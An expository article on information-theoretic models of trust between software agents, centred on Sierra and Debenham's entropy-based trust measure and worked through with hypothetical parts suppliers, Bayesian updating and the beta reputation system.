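# Trust as Inference from Information: How Agents Decide Whom to Rely On

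## Trust, reliance and the measures of information

Computational trust is the study of how one agent can decide, from the evidence it has, whether to depend on another. An agent is anything that acts on its own aims, such as a person, a company, a purchasing program or a router in a network. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the subject in the 1990s, borrowing from sociology, economics and philosophy. One line of their work uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. In *An Information-Based model for Trust*, Sierra and Debenham (2005) proposed that trust is a measure of how uncertain the outcome of an agreement is. Other researchers and most philosophers disagree with this definition.

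A small market makes it easier to compare their accounts. A buyer agent needs parts and can order them from one of three suppliers, Ash, Birch or Cedar. All three sign the same contract. The parts that arrive may be better than promised, as promised or worse, and the buyer finds out which only after it has paid. Suppose the suppliers' actual habits are these:

| Supplier | Better than promised | As promised | Worse than promised |
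|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Birch | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Cedar | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The table gives each supplier's trustworthiness, meaning how it is actually disposed to act, whatever the buyer believes. Trust is an attitude of the truster (here the buyer), and trustworthiness is a property of the trustee (here the supplier), as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Reliance is conduct. The buyer relies on Cedar if it runs down its own stock and so will be in trouble if Cedar fails. It can do that without trusting Cedar at all, for example because nobody else has parts this week. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that to rely on something is to plan around its happening, and a buyer can plan around a delivery that it half expects to go wrong. Reputation is what third parties believe or report about a supplier, as opposed to the buyer's own experience.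 (Sierra and Debenham use the word more narrowly, for an institution's endorsement.) Any of these can diverge from the others. For example, Birch may have a bad reputation only because Cedar's owner spreads stories about it.

### Why software needed a theory of trust

In the doctoral thesis *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) observed that designers of multi-agent systems assumed agents were trustworthy. That assumption works in a laboratory, where everyone expects cooperation, but not outside it. Marsh pointed to telephone networks, whose nodes constantly decide which neighbours to route traffic through, and to the Internet Worm of the late 1980s, which exploited connections between hosts that treated each other as trusted. Online markets made the problem more pressing. In *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) described a seller that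 ships poor goods, leaves the market as soon as the money arrives and returns under a new identity. Well-designed market rules reduce the temptation to cheat, but an agent still has to judge its partners from its own dealings with them and from what others say.

Wireless ad hoc networks have no base stations, so their devices must forward one another's packets, and the networks work poorly when devices drop them. In *Information theoretic framework of trust modeling and evaluation for ad hoc networks*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2006) designed a scheme in which nodes keep trust records on how well other nodes forward packets and how good their recommendations about other nodes are. In simulations the scheme raised the network's throughput and detected malicious nodes.

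Marsh had already tried to put numbers on trust. In Marsh's formalism one agent's general trust in another runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1, because blind trust would involve no consideration of the trustee at all. Trust also varies with the task (Marsh would let a brother drive to the airport but not fly the plane), so for each situation the agent multiplies three numbers: what it stands to gain, how important the situation is to it, and its general trust in the partner. It cooperates if the product exceeds a threshold, namely

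threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust).

Suppose the buyer puts its gain at 0.8, the importance at 0.5 and its general trust in Ash at 0.5. Its trust in this situation is then 0.2. If it puts the risk at 0.2 and Ash's competence at 0.5, the threshold is 0.1, so the buyer orders.

Marsh noted that, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, the formula treats an agent as trusting when it distrusts its partner and expects to lose from the deal. It is also hard to say what the 0.2 measures. Later models grew more elaborate, and Marsh has since complained, in eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, that nobody without a PhD in maths can follow them. Information theory offers quantities with a fixed meaning, and calculating its basic measures requires nothing harder than a logarithm.

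### Entropy and relative entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, developed the theory to deal with messages sent over noisy channels. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise: 1 bit for an even chance, 2 bits for one chance in four, 3.32 bits for one in ten. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes,

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p).

If the buyer asks only whether a delivery falls short, there are two possible outcomes, and a supplier that falls short half the time has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Ash falls short one time in ten, so its entropy is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits. With three outcomes, the maximum is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, reached when all three are equally likely. Measured over three outcomes, Ash has an entropy of 0.92 bits, Birch 1.30 and Cedar 0.92.

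Ash and Cedar have the same entropy because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcomes they belong to. Cedar's deliveries are as predictable as Ash's, but they are usually bad. Although Birch falls short no more often than Ash, it has the highest entropy because it often sends something better than it promised. If the buyer goes back to sorting deliveries into "short" and "not short", Ash and Birch both have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The entropy therefore depends partly on the categories the buyer chooses.

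Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another. Let p be the probabilities with which deliveries actually turn out and q the probabilities the buyer expects. Then

D(p‖q) = Σ p · log₂(p/q)

is the extra surprise per delivery that the buyer suffers for expecting the wrong thing. It is zero only when p and q agree. A buyer that orders from Birch but expects Ash's figures suffers 0.6 × log₂ 6 + 0.3 × log₂(3/8), which comes to 1.13 bits. (The "worse" column adds nothing, since both suppliers have 10% there.) A buyer that orders from Ash but expects Birch's figures suffers only 0.87 bits. The measure is not symmetric, because the average runs over what actually happens: the buyer that expects Ash keeps receiving better-than-promised parts that it thought rare. Certainty is dangerous here. If the buyer gives a worse delivery a probability of zero and such deliveries do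 occur, the relative entropy is infinite.

### Learning from a delivery

Now let a seller turn up under a new name, like the one that Ramchurn and colleagues worried about. The buyer knows that it is either Ash or Cedar and has no idea which. Bayes' rule fixes how far an observation should shift its opinion, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

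The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the seller is Ash than if it is Cedar. A delivery as promised has a probability of 0.8 from Ash and 0.1 from Cedar, which gives a ratio of 8. Even odds therefore become 8 to 1, and the probability that the seller is Ash rises from 50% to 89%. A second such delivery makes the odds 64 to 1, if each delivery is independent of the last. A more suspicious buyer that began at 4 to 1 against Ash would have reached only 2 to 1 in favour after the first delivery. A delivery worse than promised has a ratio of 1/8 and moves the odds just as far towards Cedar. A delivery better than promised has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, because Ash and Cedar send those equally often.

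Before ordering, the buyer may also want to know how much it can expect to learn from a delivery. Mutual information measures this as the entropy of what the buyer wants to know, minus the average entropy that will remain after it sees the delivery. Here the seller's identity starts at 1 bit. Nine times in ten the delivery will be either as promised or worse, which leaves odds of 8 to 1 in favour of one identity or the other and an entropy of 0.50 bits. One time in ten it will be better than promised, and the entropy will stay at 1 bit. The average remainder is 0.55 bits, so one delivery carries 0.45 bits about the seller's identity. Mutual information, unlike relative entropy, is symmetric, so learning the seller's identity would also remove 0.45 bits, on average, of the buyer's uncertainty about the delivery.

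### Probabilities from partial information

Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, but a buyer that meets a stranger may have very little information, such as an average. The physicist E. T. Jaynes developed the principle of maximum entropy for such cases. The agent adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts, which Jaynes described as "maximally noncommittal". If the buyer knows nothing about a new supplier, it gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. If it knows only that the supplier falls short one time in ten, it assigns probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. If the outcomes are scored +1, 0 and −1, from best to worst, and the buyer knows only that the average score is 3/7, maximum entropy gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so each outcome is twice as likely as the next worse one.

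Critics object that the answer depends on how the agent lists the outcomes. A buyer that knows nothing and distinguishes three outcomes gives a short delivery a probability of one in three, but if it distinguishes only "short" and "not short", it gives the same event a probability of one in two. Sierra and Debenham reply that the choice of categories expresses what an agent expected beforehand, and that agents in a regulated electronic marketplace share one set of categories anyway. Shared categories make the agents more likely to agree with each other, but the probabilities they agree on may still be wrong.

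Minimum relative entropy updating is for an agent that already has an opinion. Of all the distributions that satisfy a new constraint, the agent picks the one with the smallest relative entropy from its old distribution. Suppose the buyer has Birch's figures right, at 60%, 30% and 10%, and then hears of a strike that raises the chance of a worse delivery to 30%. Its new figures should be 47%, 23% and 30%. The first two outcomes stay at two to one because the news didn't affect their relative chances. This revision has a relative entropy of 0.22 bits from the old figures. Had the buyer taken all twenty percentage points from "as promised", the relative entropy would have been 0.32 bits, a bigger change than was needed to meet the constraint.

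*Entropic Updating of Probability and Density Matrices* (2017) bases the method on a principle of minimal updating, which is to change a distribution only as far as new information requires. It also notes that researchers once thought Bayes' rule, which handles data, was unrelated to Jaynes's method, which handles averages. The two are compatible, and Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, showed that Bayesian updating is a special case of updating by relative entropy. For example, if the buyer learns for certain that Birch's next delivery will not be worse than promised, minimizing relative entropy gives the other two outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, as ordinary conditioning does. Maximum entropy is also a special case. When the old distribution gives all three outcomes equal probability, the relative entropy of any new distribution is log₂ 3 minus its entropy, so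 minimizing relative entropy maximizes entropy.

### What is left for trust to be

A truster can use these tools to work out probabilities and measure the uncertainty in them. Suppose the buyer knows the exact figures in the table for all three suppliers. Does trusting a supplier then involve anything more than knowing those figures?

Sierra and Debenham treat trust as the predictability of the outcome, so the buyer can compute it from the figures as a quantity of information. Many other computational models, along with what philosophers call risk-assessment views, equate trust with estimated reliability, meaning the probability that the trustee will perform. Some of these models also include the amount of evidence behind that probability. The political theorist Russell Hardin took trust to be a judgement that the trustee wants the relationship to continue and therefore counts the truster's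 interests among its own. Philosophers who separate trust from mere reliance hold that it is an attitude no estimate captures, such as counting on the other's goodwill, so that a failure can amount to betrayal.

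## Trust as low uncertainty about what a partner will do

Most buyers have to estimate figures like those for Ash, Birch and Cedar from a few deliveries and what other agents tell them. Sierra and Debenham designed their model for an agent in that position. Their agents negotiate over several issues at once, such as price, quality and warranty, and then sign a contract. The outcome often differs from what they signed, for example when goods arrive late, the quality disappoints or the seller adds a charge. Sierra and Debenham therefore think a theory of trust should mainly model what an agent expects to happen when the contract is carried out, so they define trust by the uncertainty of the outcome.

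Predictability is very useful to anyone who has to plan, though defining trust this way sounds odd because people normally trust someone to do something good, not just something predictable. If one haulier always arrives three days late, and another arrives anywhere between two days early and five days late, the buyer can order from the first three days sooner. The second is less late on average, but using it requires a permanent stock of spare parts. Sierra and Debenham make a similar point about people, who tend to stay with a butcher who is good enough and prefer a future they can foresee, even if it is nothing special. Partners who know what to expect on an issue can also leave it out of their negotiations, and an agent that expects a particular shortfall can ask for better terms to compensate.

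### Watching conduct instead of guessing at motives

The model starts from Sierra and Debenham's Information Principle, under which an agent's information base contains only facts it has observed. Where it lacks observations, the agent may speculate about the facts. But it could never observe a competitor's utility function, deadlines or motives, so it leaves them out altogether. It does not assume that the competitor is trying to maximize anything.

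*Information-Based Agents Model other Agents by Observing their Actions*, a companion paper by Debenham, gives the reason: guessing at an opponent's motives leads to endless counter-speculation. Suppose Cedar rejects the buyer's price. The buyer may suspect that Cedar needs the order and is bluffing. Cedar can foresee that suspicion and may feign desperation to make the buyer overconfident. The buyer then has to consider what Cedar believes about the buyer's beliefs, what Cedar expects the buyer to make of that, and so on. No observation will settle the matter at any level. Game theorists usually end the regress by assuming that both parties are rational and know this about each other. The buyer cannot check that assumption either, but it can check what Cedar promised last month and what Cedar delivered.

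Sierra and Debenham's second objection to game theory concerns how an agent decides whether to accept a deal. In the textbook treatment, the agent accepts if the deal's surplus exceeds some margin. When the surplus is uncertain, the agent needs a probability distribution for it and a measure of its own risk aversion. Sierra and Debenham consider this calculation futile if the underlying information is unreliable and ageing. They would have the agent directly estimate the probability that the deal is acceptable, given what it knows. A higher probability then doesn't mean that a deal is better, since the agent may just know more about it. The agent can also work backwards through the calculation to find which piece of information is most worth checking.

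Debenham is more conciliatory and allows an agent that knows its own utility function to maximize it, because the principle governs what goes into the agent's information, not how the agent uses it.

The model assumes more about motives than the principle suggests. When an agent knows nothing about its opponent, Sierra and Debenham have it assume that whatever makes a deal more attractive to one side makes it less attractive to the other. In Debenham's example, an agent buying a second-hand car assumes that the seller prefers more money and a shorter warranty. In practice, the principle excludes elaborate theories of motive but allows obvious assumptions like these, which are safe in most markets.

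### From possible worlds to a forecast

The agent stores its information as sentences in a simple logic. A possible world assigns true or false to every basic sentence. The agent's knowledge is whatever it treats as certain, and it rules out the worlds that contradict this knowledge. Its beliefs are sentences with probabilities attached, and each belief limits how the agent can distribute probability over the remaining worlds. Among the distributions that satisfy these limits, the agent chooses the one with maximum entropy. The probability of any other sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.

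For example, the sentences "Ash's next delivery will fall short" and "Birch's next delivery will fall short" give four possible worlds. Suppose the buyer knows that Ash makes a component for Birch, so Birch falls short whenever Ash does. This eliminates the world in which only Ash falls short. If the buyer also believes that Ash has a 10% chance of falling short, the world in which both fall short gets 10%, and maximizing entropy means dividing the other 90% equally between the two remaining worlds. The buyer concludes that Birch has a 55% chance of falling short.

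Anyone who has dealt with Birch would find that figure absurd. Debenham admits that maximum entropy inference assumes the information base contains everything there is to know, so an agent that lacks a relevant fact may behave strangely. He lists three other difficulties. The method needs consistent beliefs, and the agent may destroy valuable information in making them consistent. It can handle an unbounded quantity such as price only by dividing it into intervals or listing every price, so the answer again depends on the choice of categories. It is also laborious because the agent must solve as many simultaneous equations as it has beliefs. Debenham accepts these drawbacks because the method produces a complete probability distribution from very few observations.

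Trust depends on the distribution P(b′|b), where b is what the supplier agreed to and b′ is what the buyer observes when the supplier carries out the contract. Sierra and Debenham chose the word "observes" because two buyers may perceive the same delivery differently. In the small market, b is a consignment of parts to a given specification, and b′ is a consignment that is better than promised, as promised or worse.

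### How experience changes the forecast

Sierra and Debenham want beliefs to fade unless experience renews them. Someone who stops buying from a butcher gradually ceases to be sure about the meat. They took their equation from ant-colony algorithms, in which artificial pheromone trails evaporate unless more ants pass along them:

P_new(b′|b) = κ · [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ · (P(b′|b) + ΔP(b′|b))].

There are n possible outcomes, and a completely ignorant agent gives each a probability of 1/n. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old opinion the agent keeps each period. ΔP is the change due to the latest observation, and κ rescales the results so they add up to 1. In a period without news, ΔP is zero and every probability moves a little closer to 1/n.

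There are two ways to calculate ΔP. The entropy-based method raises the probability of whatever the buyer has just observed from P to P + ν(1 − P), where ν also lies between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the other probabilities by minimum relative entropy updating. Suppose the buyer starts with three equally likely outcomes, uses ν = 0.3 and ρ = 0.9, and receives a delivery as promised. The probability of "as promised" rises from 0.333 to 0.333 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.533, and the other two outcomes share the remaining 0.467 equally. Decay then lowers the 0.533 to 0.1/3 + 0.9 × 0.533 = 0.513 and raises each of the others from 0.233 to 0.243. If the next period passes without an order, the 0.513 falls to 0.495.

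A second delivery as promised would instead have taken it to 0.627, and a third to 0.698. But with these settings the figure can never exceed 0.82, no matter how many deliveries go well, because at that level the decay in each period cancels what a delivery adds. Decay also makes the buyer underrate good suppliers. Ash delivers as promised 80% of the time, but a buyer that orders from Ash every period will estimate only 67% on average, because decay keeps moving the estimate towards one third. A value of ρ closer to 1 reduces this distortion, but it also keeps the buyer confident for longer about suppliers it no longer deals with.

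The value of ν is harder to justify, because the model doesn't derive it from anything. It represents how strongly the buyer believes that what has happened once will happen again. Under Bayes' rule, one more delivery would barely change the estimate of a buyer with a long record. Here the hundredth delivery has the same weight as the first, so one short delivery from Ash would lower an estimate of 67% to 46%, whatever came before. That works well in a market where suppliers change their habits without warning, but poorly in a stable one.

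Experience with one contract should also affect expectations about others. If the supplier carries out another contract exactly as promised, the entropy-based method raises the probability that it will do the same on this one. If it does better than promised on the other contract, the method raises the total probability of the outcomes that the buyer would prefer to what this contract promises. Suppose the buyer correctly estimates that Birch's bolts have a 60% chance of being better than promised, a 30% chance of being as promised and a 10% chance of being worse. An order of nuts from Birch then turns out better than promised. If the strength of the connection between the two contracts is 0.2, the probability of better bolts rises from 60% to 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 68%. The other two probabilities keep their ratio of three to one and fall to 24% and 8%. If the nuts were worse than promised,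 the method would raise the total probability of the outcomes that the buyer likes less in the same way.

The other method of calculating ΔP relies on similarity. Each execution gets a score for how well it matches its contract. The score is 1 if the buyer prefers the execution to what the supplier promised, and otherwise measures how closely it resembles the promise. ΔP is largest for the outcomes of the new contract whose scores are closest to the one just observed. Suppose a worse delivery scores 0.4 and the nuts arrive worse than promised. A buyer that considered all three outcomes equally likely for bolts would now put the probability of worse bolts at 47% and the other two at 26% each. A better delivery and an exact one both score 1, so their probabilities change together, and a buyer using this method can't distinguish a supplier that exceeds its promises from one that only keeps them.

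The equation also has no term for how similar two goods are. In Sierra and Debenham's example, someone who gets poor lamb chops from a butcher should expect similar trouble with chicken. Under the equation, however, the poor chops would reduce trust in the butcher as a supplier of bread or legal advice just as much as in chicken.

### Preferences, power and reputation

The agent can also learn from information other than observed deliveries. The model represents this information as constraints on the agent's probabilities, and the agent again applies minimum relative entropy updating.

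A partner's statements about its preferences affect the agent's estimate of which deals the partner would accept. Suppose Birch announces that it prefers payment in advance to payment on delivery, and the buyer thinks this is 80% likely to be true. The buyer then revises its estimates so that deals with advance payment have 80% of the two kinds' combined probability. This respects the Information Principle because the buyer has observed the announcement.

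Power affects the agent's own decisions. A designer can build a "meek" agent by requiring it to be more likely to accept a proposal from a powerful agent than the same proposal from a weak one. Reputation changes P(b′|b). If a respected trade association endorses a stranger and the buyer gives the endorsement a strength of 0.25, the probability of a better delivery rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the probabilities of the other two outcomes fall to 1/4 each.

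When the agent finally has to decide on a deal, it may combine all this in a weighted average:

probability of accepting = κ₁ × trust + κ₂ × power + κ₃ × reputation,

where the three weights add up to 1. Sierra and Debenham suggest a large weight on trust for a cautious agent, on power for a meek one and on reputation for a benevolent one. Trust also imposes a constraint of its own, which is that the agent should be more willing to accept a given deal from a partner it trusts more. Whether that is good advice depends on how the model gets from P(b′|b) to a trust value.

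### Two formulas and a predictable cheat

Sierra and Debenham offer two formulas. The first uses entropy:

T = 1 + (1/B\*) · Σ P(b′|b) · log P(b′|b).

The sum runs over the executions b′ that the agent prefers to the contract b. B\* is the logarithm of the number of such executions, or 1 if there is only one. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the sum can only lower trust from 1, and trust is lower the more the outcomes vary. To measure its overall trust in a partner, the agent averages over the contracts the partner might sign. This formula is recommended for cases where any departure from the contract is undesirable.

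The second formula is for an agent that is happy to get more than it bargained for. It uses relative entropy:

T = 1 − Σ P(b′) · log [P(b′)/P(b′|b)].

The sum covers the same executions as before. P(b′) is the distribution of what the agent would accept, and the formula compares it with the distribution of what the agent expects to see. The closer the two distributions are, the higher the trust.

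A fourth supplier, Dogwood, makes a good test because it always sends something worse than it promised. The table gives trust values in all four suppliers for a buyer that knows their exact habits, using logarithms to base 2. The first column of figures counts only "better", since strictly that is the only outcome preferred to the contract. The other two columns use a looser reading of the definition and also count "as promised". The last column assumes that the buyer's acceptance is divided equally between "better" and "as promised", with nothing for "worse".

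| Supplier | Entropy formula, "better" only | Entropy formula, "better" and "as promised" | Relative-entropy formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Birch | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Cedar | 0.67 | 0.34 | −1.32 |
| Dogwood | 1 | 1 | −∞ |

The entropy formula gives Dogwood a trust value of 1, making it the most trustworthy supplier in the market. The outcomes the agent prefers from Dogwood all have a probability of zero, so they subtract nothing from the formula's initial 1, and the sum leaves out the outcome that does occur. Yet Sierra and Debenham state that if an agent systematically observes some execution that it does not prefer to the contract, "the trust value will be 0". Leaving out the bad outcomes was presumably meant to bring the agent's preferences into the formula, but it also means that probability moved to a bad outcome does not lower a supplier's trust value.

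Putting the bad outcomes back into the sum would not help. Dogwood is perfectly predictable, so its entropy is zero whichever outcomes are included, and it would still score 1. Ash and Cedar would tie because their entropies are equal. No formula that uses entropy alone can distinguish a supplier that reliably does well from one that reliably does badly. The agent also needs to know whether it will like the outcome it predicts. That requires at least a preference ordering over outcomes, and the ordering has to affect the value of each outcome, not just which ones are counted.

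Even an ordering may not be enough. A supplier that always sends 99 bolts out of 100 and one that always sends an empty box both count as "always worse". To distinguish them, the buyer has to know how much worse each delivery is, and a scale for measuring that begins to resemble the utility function that Sierra and Debenham hoped to avoid.

The relative-entropy formula does much better, ranking the suppliers in the order that most buyers would choose, with Birch first and Dogwood last. But it measures resemblance to a target, so a departure for the better lowers the score as much as any other. A supplier that always sent something better than it promised would also score minus infinity, because the buyer in this example expects half of its acceptable deliveries to be exactly as promised and this supplier never sends any. Decay softens the result by keeping every probability above zero. If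 the buyer had learned about both suppliers with ν = 0.3 and ρ = 0.9, its trust would settle at 0.12 in the supplier that is always better and at −1.47 in Dogwood, but 0.12 is still strangely low for a supplier that never sends anything worse than it promised.

The choice of target and the direction of the comparison both matter. In *The examination of an information-based approach to trust*, Harbers, Verbrugge and colleagues built an agent to test the model in a simulated market. For this agent, they swapped the two distributions, so the average was taken over what the partner does.

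### A sign for bad outcomes

Engineers working on wireless networks met the same problem and solved it with a minus sign. A node in such a network needs to know whether its neighbour will forward a packet, which is a question with only two answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2004), in *Trust Modeling and Evaluation for Ad Hoc Networks*, an early report on the scheme that they published in 2006, also take trust to be a function of uncertainty. If p is the probability that the neighbour will forward the packet, and H(p) is the entropy of the two outcomes, then

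T = 1 − H(p) when p is at least 0.5, and

T = H(p) − 1 when p is below 0.5.

Trust is 1 in a node that certainly forwards packets, 0 at even chances and −1 in a node that certainly drops them. In the last case there is no uncertainty either, and Sun and colleagues remark that one could say the node "trusts" its neighbour not to act. The sign does the work of a preference ordering. Applied to whether a delivery is at least as good as promised, the formula gives Dogwood −1, Cedar −0.28, and Ash and Birch 0.53 each. (With only two outcomes, Birch again gets no credit for its better deliveries.)

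The sign is available only because there are two outcomes, one good and one bad, with an obvious neutral point halfway between them. It also changes what trust means. T always increases with p, from −1 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so it contains exactly the same information as the probability that the neighbour will perform. Entropy only stretches the scale, so that differences close to certainty count for much more. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 adds 0.03 to trust, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.47. That may be a sensible way to express trust, but a node will always rank its neighbours in the same order by T as by p.

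Sun and colleagues return to probabilities when a node chooses a route. They rate a route by multiplying the probabilities that each node along it will forward packets. They also compared two versions of their scheme, one combining recommendations as trust values and the other as probabilities. They simulated a network of 50 nodes in which malicious nodes dropped 65–75% of the packets they received. Without trust records, four malicious nodes were enough to raise the average packet loss to 25%. With trust records, it took more than eleven to do so, and the two versions performed about equally well. Keeping records of conduct clearly helped, but the simulation provides no evidence that expressing them as entropy did.

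Their nodes also give each observation less weight as it ages, so p returns to 0.5 and trust to 0 if nothing new comes in. This resembles Sierra and Debenham's decay towards ignorance. However, a stranger and a node known to drop exactly half its packets both get a trust value of 0. Models that keep track of the amount of evidence avoid this confusion.

### Honour, reliability and long relationships

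Sierra and Debenham repaired many of these faults over the next several years. The 2005 model applied only to signed contracts, but negotiators also promise rewards, make threats and pass on information. *Trust and honour in information-based agency* (2006) therefore added a second measure, honour, for the integrity of what a partner says during an argument. An agent calculates honour by comparing what the partner said it would do with what the agent then observed. A threat counts as a commitment, so a supplier that carries out its threats is honourable in this sense.

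A third measure, reliability, concerns the accuracy of information. *Unifying Trust, Honour and Reliability* (Debenham and Sierra, 2008) describes how to estimate it once the truth is known. Suppose Birch predicted that interest rates would rise by half a point and they rose by a quarter. The buyer works out what it would have expected if it had fully believed Birch, and if it had received the correct figure. It then finds how much weight on Birch's message would have brought its expectations closest to the correct ones. That weight is Birch's observed reliability, and the buyer uses it to decide how far to believe Birch's next message on a similar subject.

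The 2008 paper also changed how beliefs decay when no news arrives. They no longer have to decay towards equal probabilities, because the agent may already know that some outcomes are more likely than others. For example, a bank that has heard nothing from a 22-year-old male borrower still knows how often 22-year-old men default. Beliefs now decay towards such background probabilities, which Debenham and Sierra call the decay limit.

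Another addition, meant to prevent an unreliable source from overwriting a good one, has a worse side effect. The agent uses a new message only if doing so moves its opinion further from the decay limit, so it accepts messages that make it surer and ignores many that should make it less sure. Suppose the limit is equal probabilities and the buyer is 90% sure that Ash will deliver as promised. If a completely reliable source warns that the true figure has dropped to 50%, the buyer discards the warning because accepting it would bring the buyer's opinion closer to the limit.

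For honour, the 2008 paper gives three alternative formulas. Debenham and Sierra's *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners* applies the same three to the execution of contracts. One is the relative entropy between an ideal distribution and the expected one. Another revises the entropy formula by first rescaling the probabilities of the acceptable outcomes so that they add up to 1. This version is undefined for Dogwood, because none of its deliveries is acceptable and the rescaling would mean dividing by zero. But a supplier that sends something worse 99 times out of 100 and something better once would get a perfect score, because its acceptable deliveries never vary.

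The remaining formula drops entropy and is an ordinary expected value. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the probability that the agent prefers that outcome to what the partner promised, and adds up the results. If the buyer scores "better" at 1, "as promised" at one half and "worse" at 0, then Birch gets 0.75, Ash 0.5, Cedar 0.15 and Dogwood 0. A supplier that always did better than promised would get 1. Of the three formulas, only this one ranks all five suppliers sensibly. Debenham and Sierra add that a partner can be too generous. A grocer who promises a 10% discount and gives 15% will please a customer, but one who gives 95% may make the customer wary.

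The *Map of Trust* also relates trust in one subject, such as lamb chops, to trust in another, such as legal advice. It does this by multiplying each adjustment by a measure of how closely related the two subjects are. It also extends trust to keeping secrets. Suppose a trader sells a customer a case of apples at cost and asks for confidentiality. Moments later a stranger asks for a quotation and turns down a fair price, and then the first customer returns for another case at cost. The trader should start to suspect that the customer told the stranger about the deal and is now buying for them. The model keeps a running estimate of how much each partner has leaked, though Debenham and Sierra concede that the "magic" lies in specifying what counts as evidence of a leak.

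Sierra and Debenham's *Information-Based Argumentation* repeats that its agents make no prior assumptions about others, yet it calls for an agent to model its partner's reasoning from what the partner says. If a customer looking for a family car objects that a grandmother couldn't climb into the one on offer, the seller can infer which of the customer's criteria is at stake and look for an argument that addresses it. This brings motives back into the account, but it is consistent with the letter of the Information Principle because all the evidence is observed speech. The paper also observes that a person choosing among the twenty to fifty cameras in a shop probably can't rank them with any confidence, even after trying them all. This is awkward for the trust formulas, because if people don't know their own preferences over complicated goods, an agent acting for them will have trouble saying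 which deliveries are better than the contract.

*Building Relationships with Trust* (Sierra and Debenham, 2013), the most thorough revision, separates the moment when a supplier performs from the later moment when the buyer can judge what the performance was worth. A car may match its specification on delivery and still disappoint after a few months on the road. Other agents' opinions and reputation now shape the decay limit, so they matter most where the buyer has little experience of its own. The buyer can also estimate whether a supplier is improving by repeating the calculation with a slower rate of decay and comparing the results. This is useful because a supplier who is slightly less trustworthy but improving may be the more interesting partner.

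In this model, an agent's beliefs about a partner fade unless it keeps dealing with that partner. Sierra and Debenham calculate how often the agent must deal with each partner to stop its certainty from declining, which in one numerical example is once every 26 periods. A buyer that placed one order per period and divided its orders equally could therefore maintain its certainty about at most 26 suppliers. Sierra and Debenham have no general method for recognizing when the context has changed in a rare and important way that makes an agent's earlier experience a poor guide.

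The chapter also redefines trust as an estimate of the value that the agent can expect from a contract, expressed as probabilities of results such as good, acceptable and bad. Sierra and Debenham contrast this with their earlier view of trust as the expected variation between what a partner signs and what it does. They also take a commitment to mean that the partner will try to act in the agent's interests, not merely that it will perform as specified. Minimum relative entropy still updates the probabilities, but the entropy of those probabilities no longer determines how much the agent trusts a partner. Dogwood, whose results are certain to be bad, now comes last.

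## Trust as estimated reliability, weighed by the evidence

By 2013, Sierra and Debenham were basing trust on the probabilities of good and bad results, the starting point for most other computational models. In these models, an agent trusts a partner to the extent that it expects the partner to perform. But two buyers can hold the same expectation even if one has seen a thousand deliveries and the other has seen none. Many of the models therefore use both a probability of good conduct and a measure of how much evidence supports it.

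### Counting successes and failures

The simplest version sorts every delivery into success or failure. It assumes that each of the supplier's deliveries succeeds with the same probability θ, regardless of how the others turned out. The buyer doesn't know θ. Before it has any experience, it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so its prior for θ is uniform, with density 1.

Suppose k of the first N deliveries succeed. The probability of such a record is proportional to θ^k · (1 − θ)^(N−k), so by Bayes' rule the buyer's new density for θ is proportional to the same expression. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution. The probability that the next delivery succeeds is the average of θ over the new density:

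P(next success) = ∫ θ^(k+1) (1 − θ)^(N−k) dθ ÷ ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(N−k) dθ.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θ^a (1 − θ)^b is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, and nearly everything cancels, leaving

P(next success) = (k + 1) / (N + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The buyer in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After one good delivery, it puts the chance of another at 2/3, and after ten good deliveries out of ten, at 11/12.

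Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned this into a rating scheme for online markets. A central server counts each trader's successes, r, and failures, s, and publishes the rating (r − s)/(r + s + 2), which runs from −1 to 1. A trader with seven successes and one failure has an 80% chance of succeeding next time and a rating of 0.6. A half-satisfied customer can report half a success and half a failure, and an expensive transaction can count for more than a cheap one. The server can combine several customers' reports by adding them up, provided the reports are honest and independent.

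### A stranger and a coin-tosser

Sun and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the probability p that a node will forward packets, then converted p into an entropy-based trust value. They rejected the simple proportion k/N because it gives 2/3 for both 2 successes out of 3 and 2,000 out of 3,000, although the second estimate has much more evidence behind it. Laplace's rule gives the longer record more trust, and they concluded that their method captures the uncertainty.

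The trust values are about 0.03 and 0.08. They differ only because the two imaginary deliveries pull the estimate for the short record down to 0.6, while they barely affect the long one. The size of the record has no other influence on the trust value. A node with one success out of one also has an estimate of 2/3, so it gets the same 0.08 as the node with 3,000 observations.

If the observed proportion is exactly one half, the imaginary deliveries don't shift the estimate. A stranger with no record and a supplier with 500 successes out of 1,000 both have a probability of 0.5 and an entropy trust value of 0, but the buyer should treat them differently. Under the uniform prior, there is a 20% chance that the stranger succeeds more than 80% of the time, so it deserves a trial if the trial is cheap enough. The other supplier almost certainly succeeds only about half the time, and a buyer with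 any alternative should avoid it. The stranger's first delivery provides 0.28 bits of mutual information about its success rate, while one more delivery from the other supplier provides less than a thousandth of a bit.

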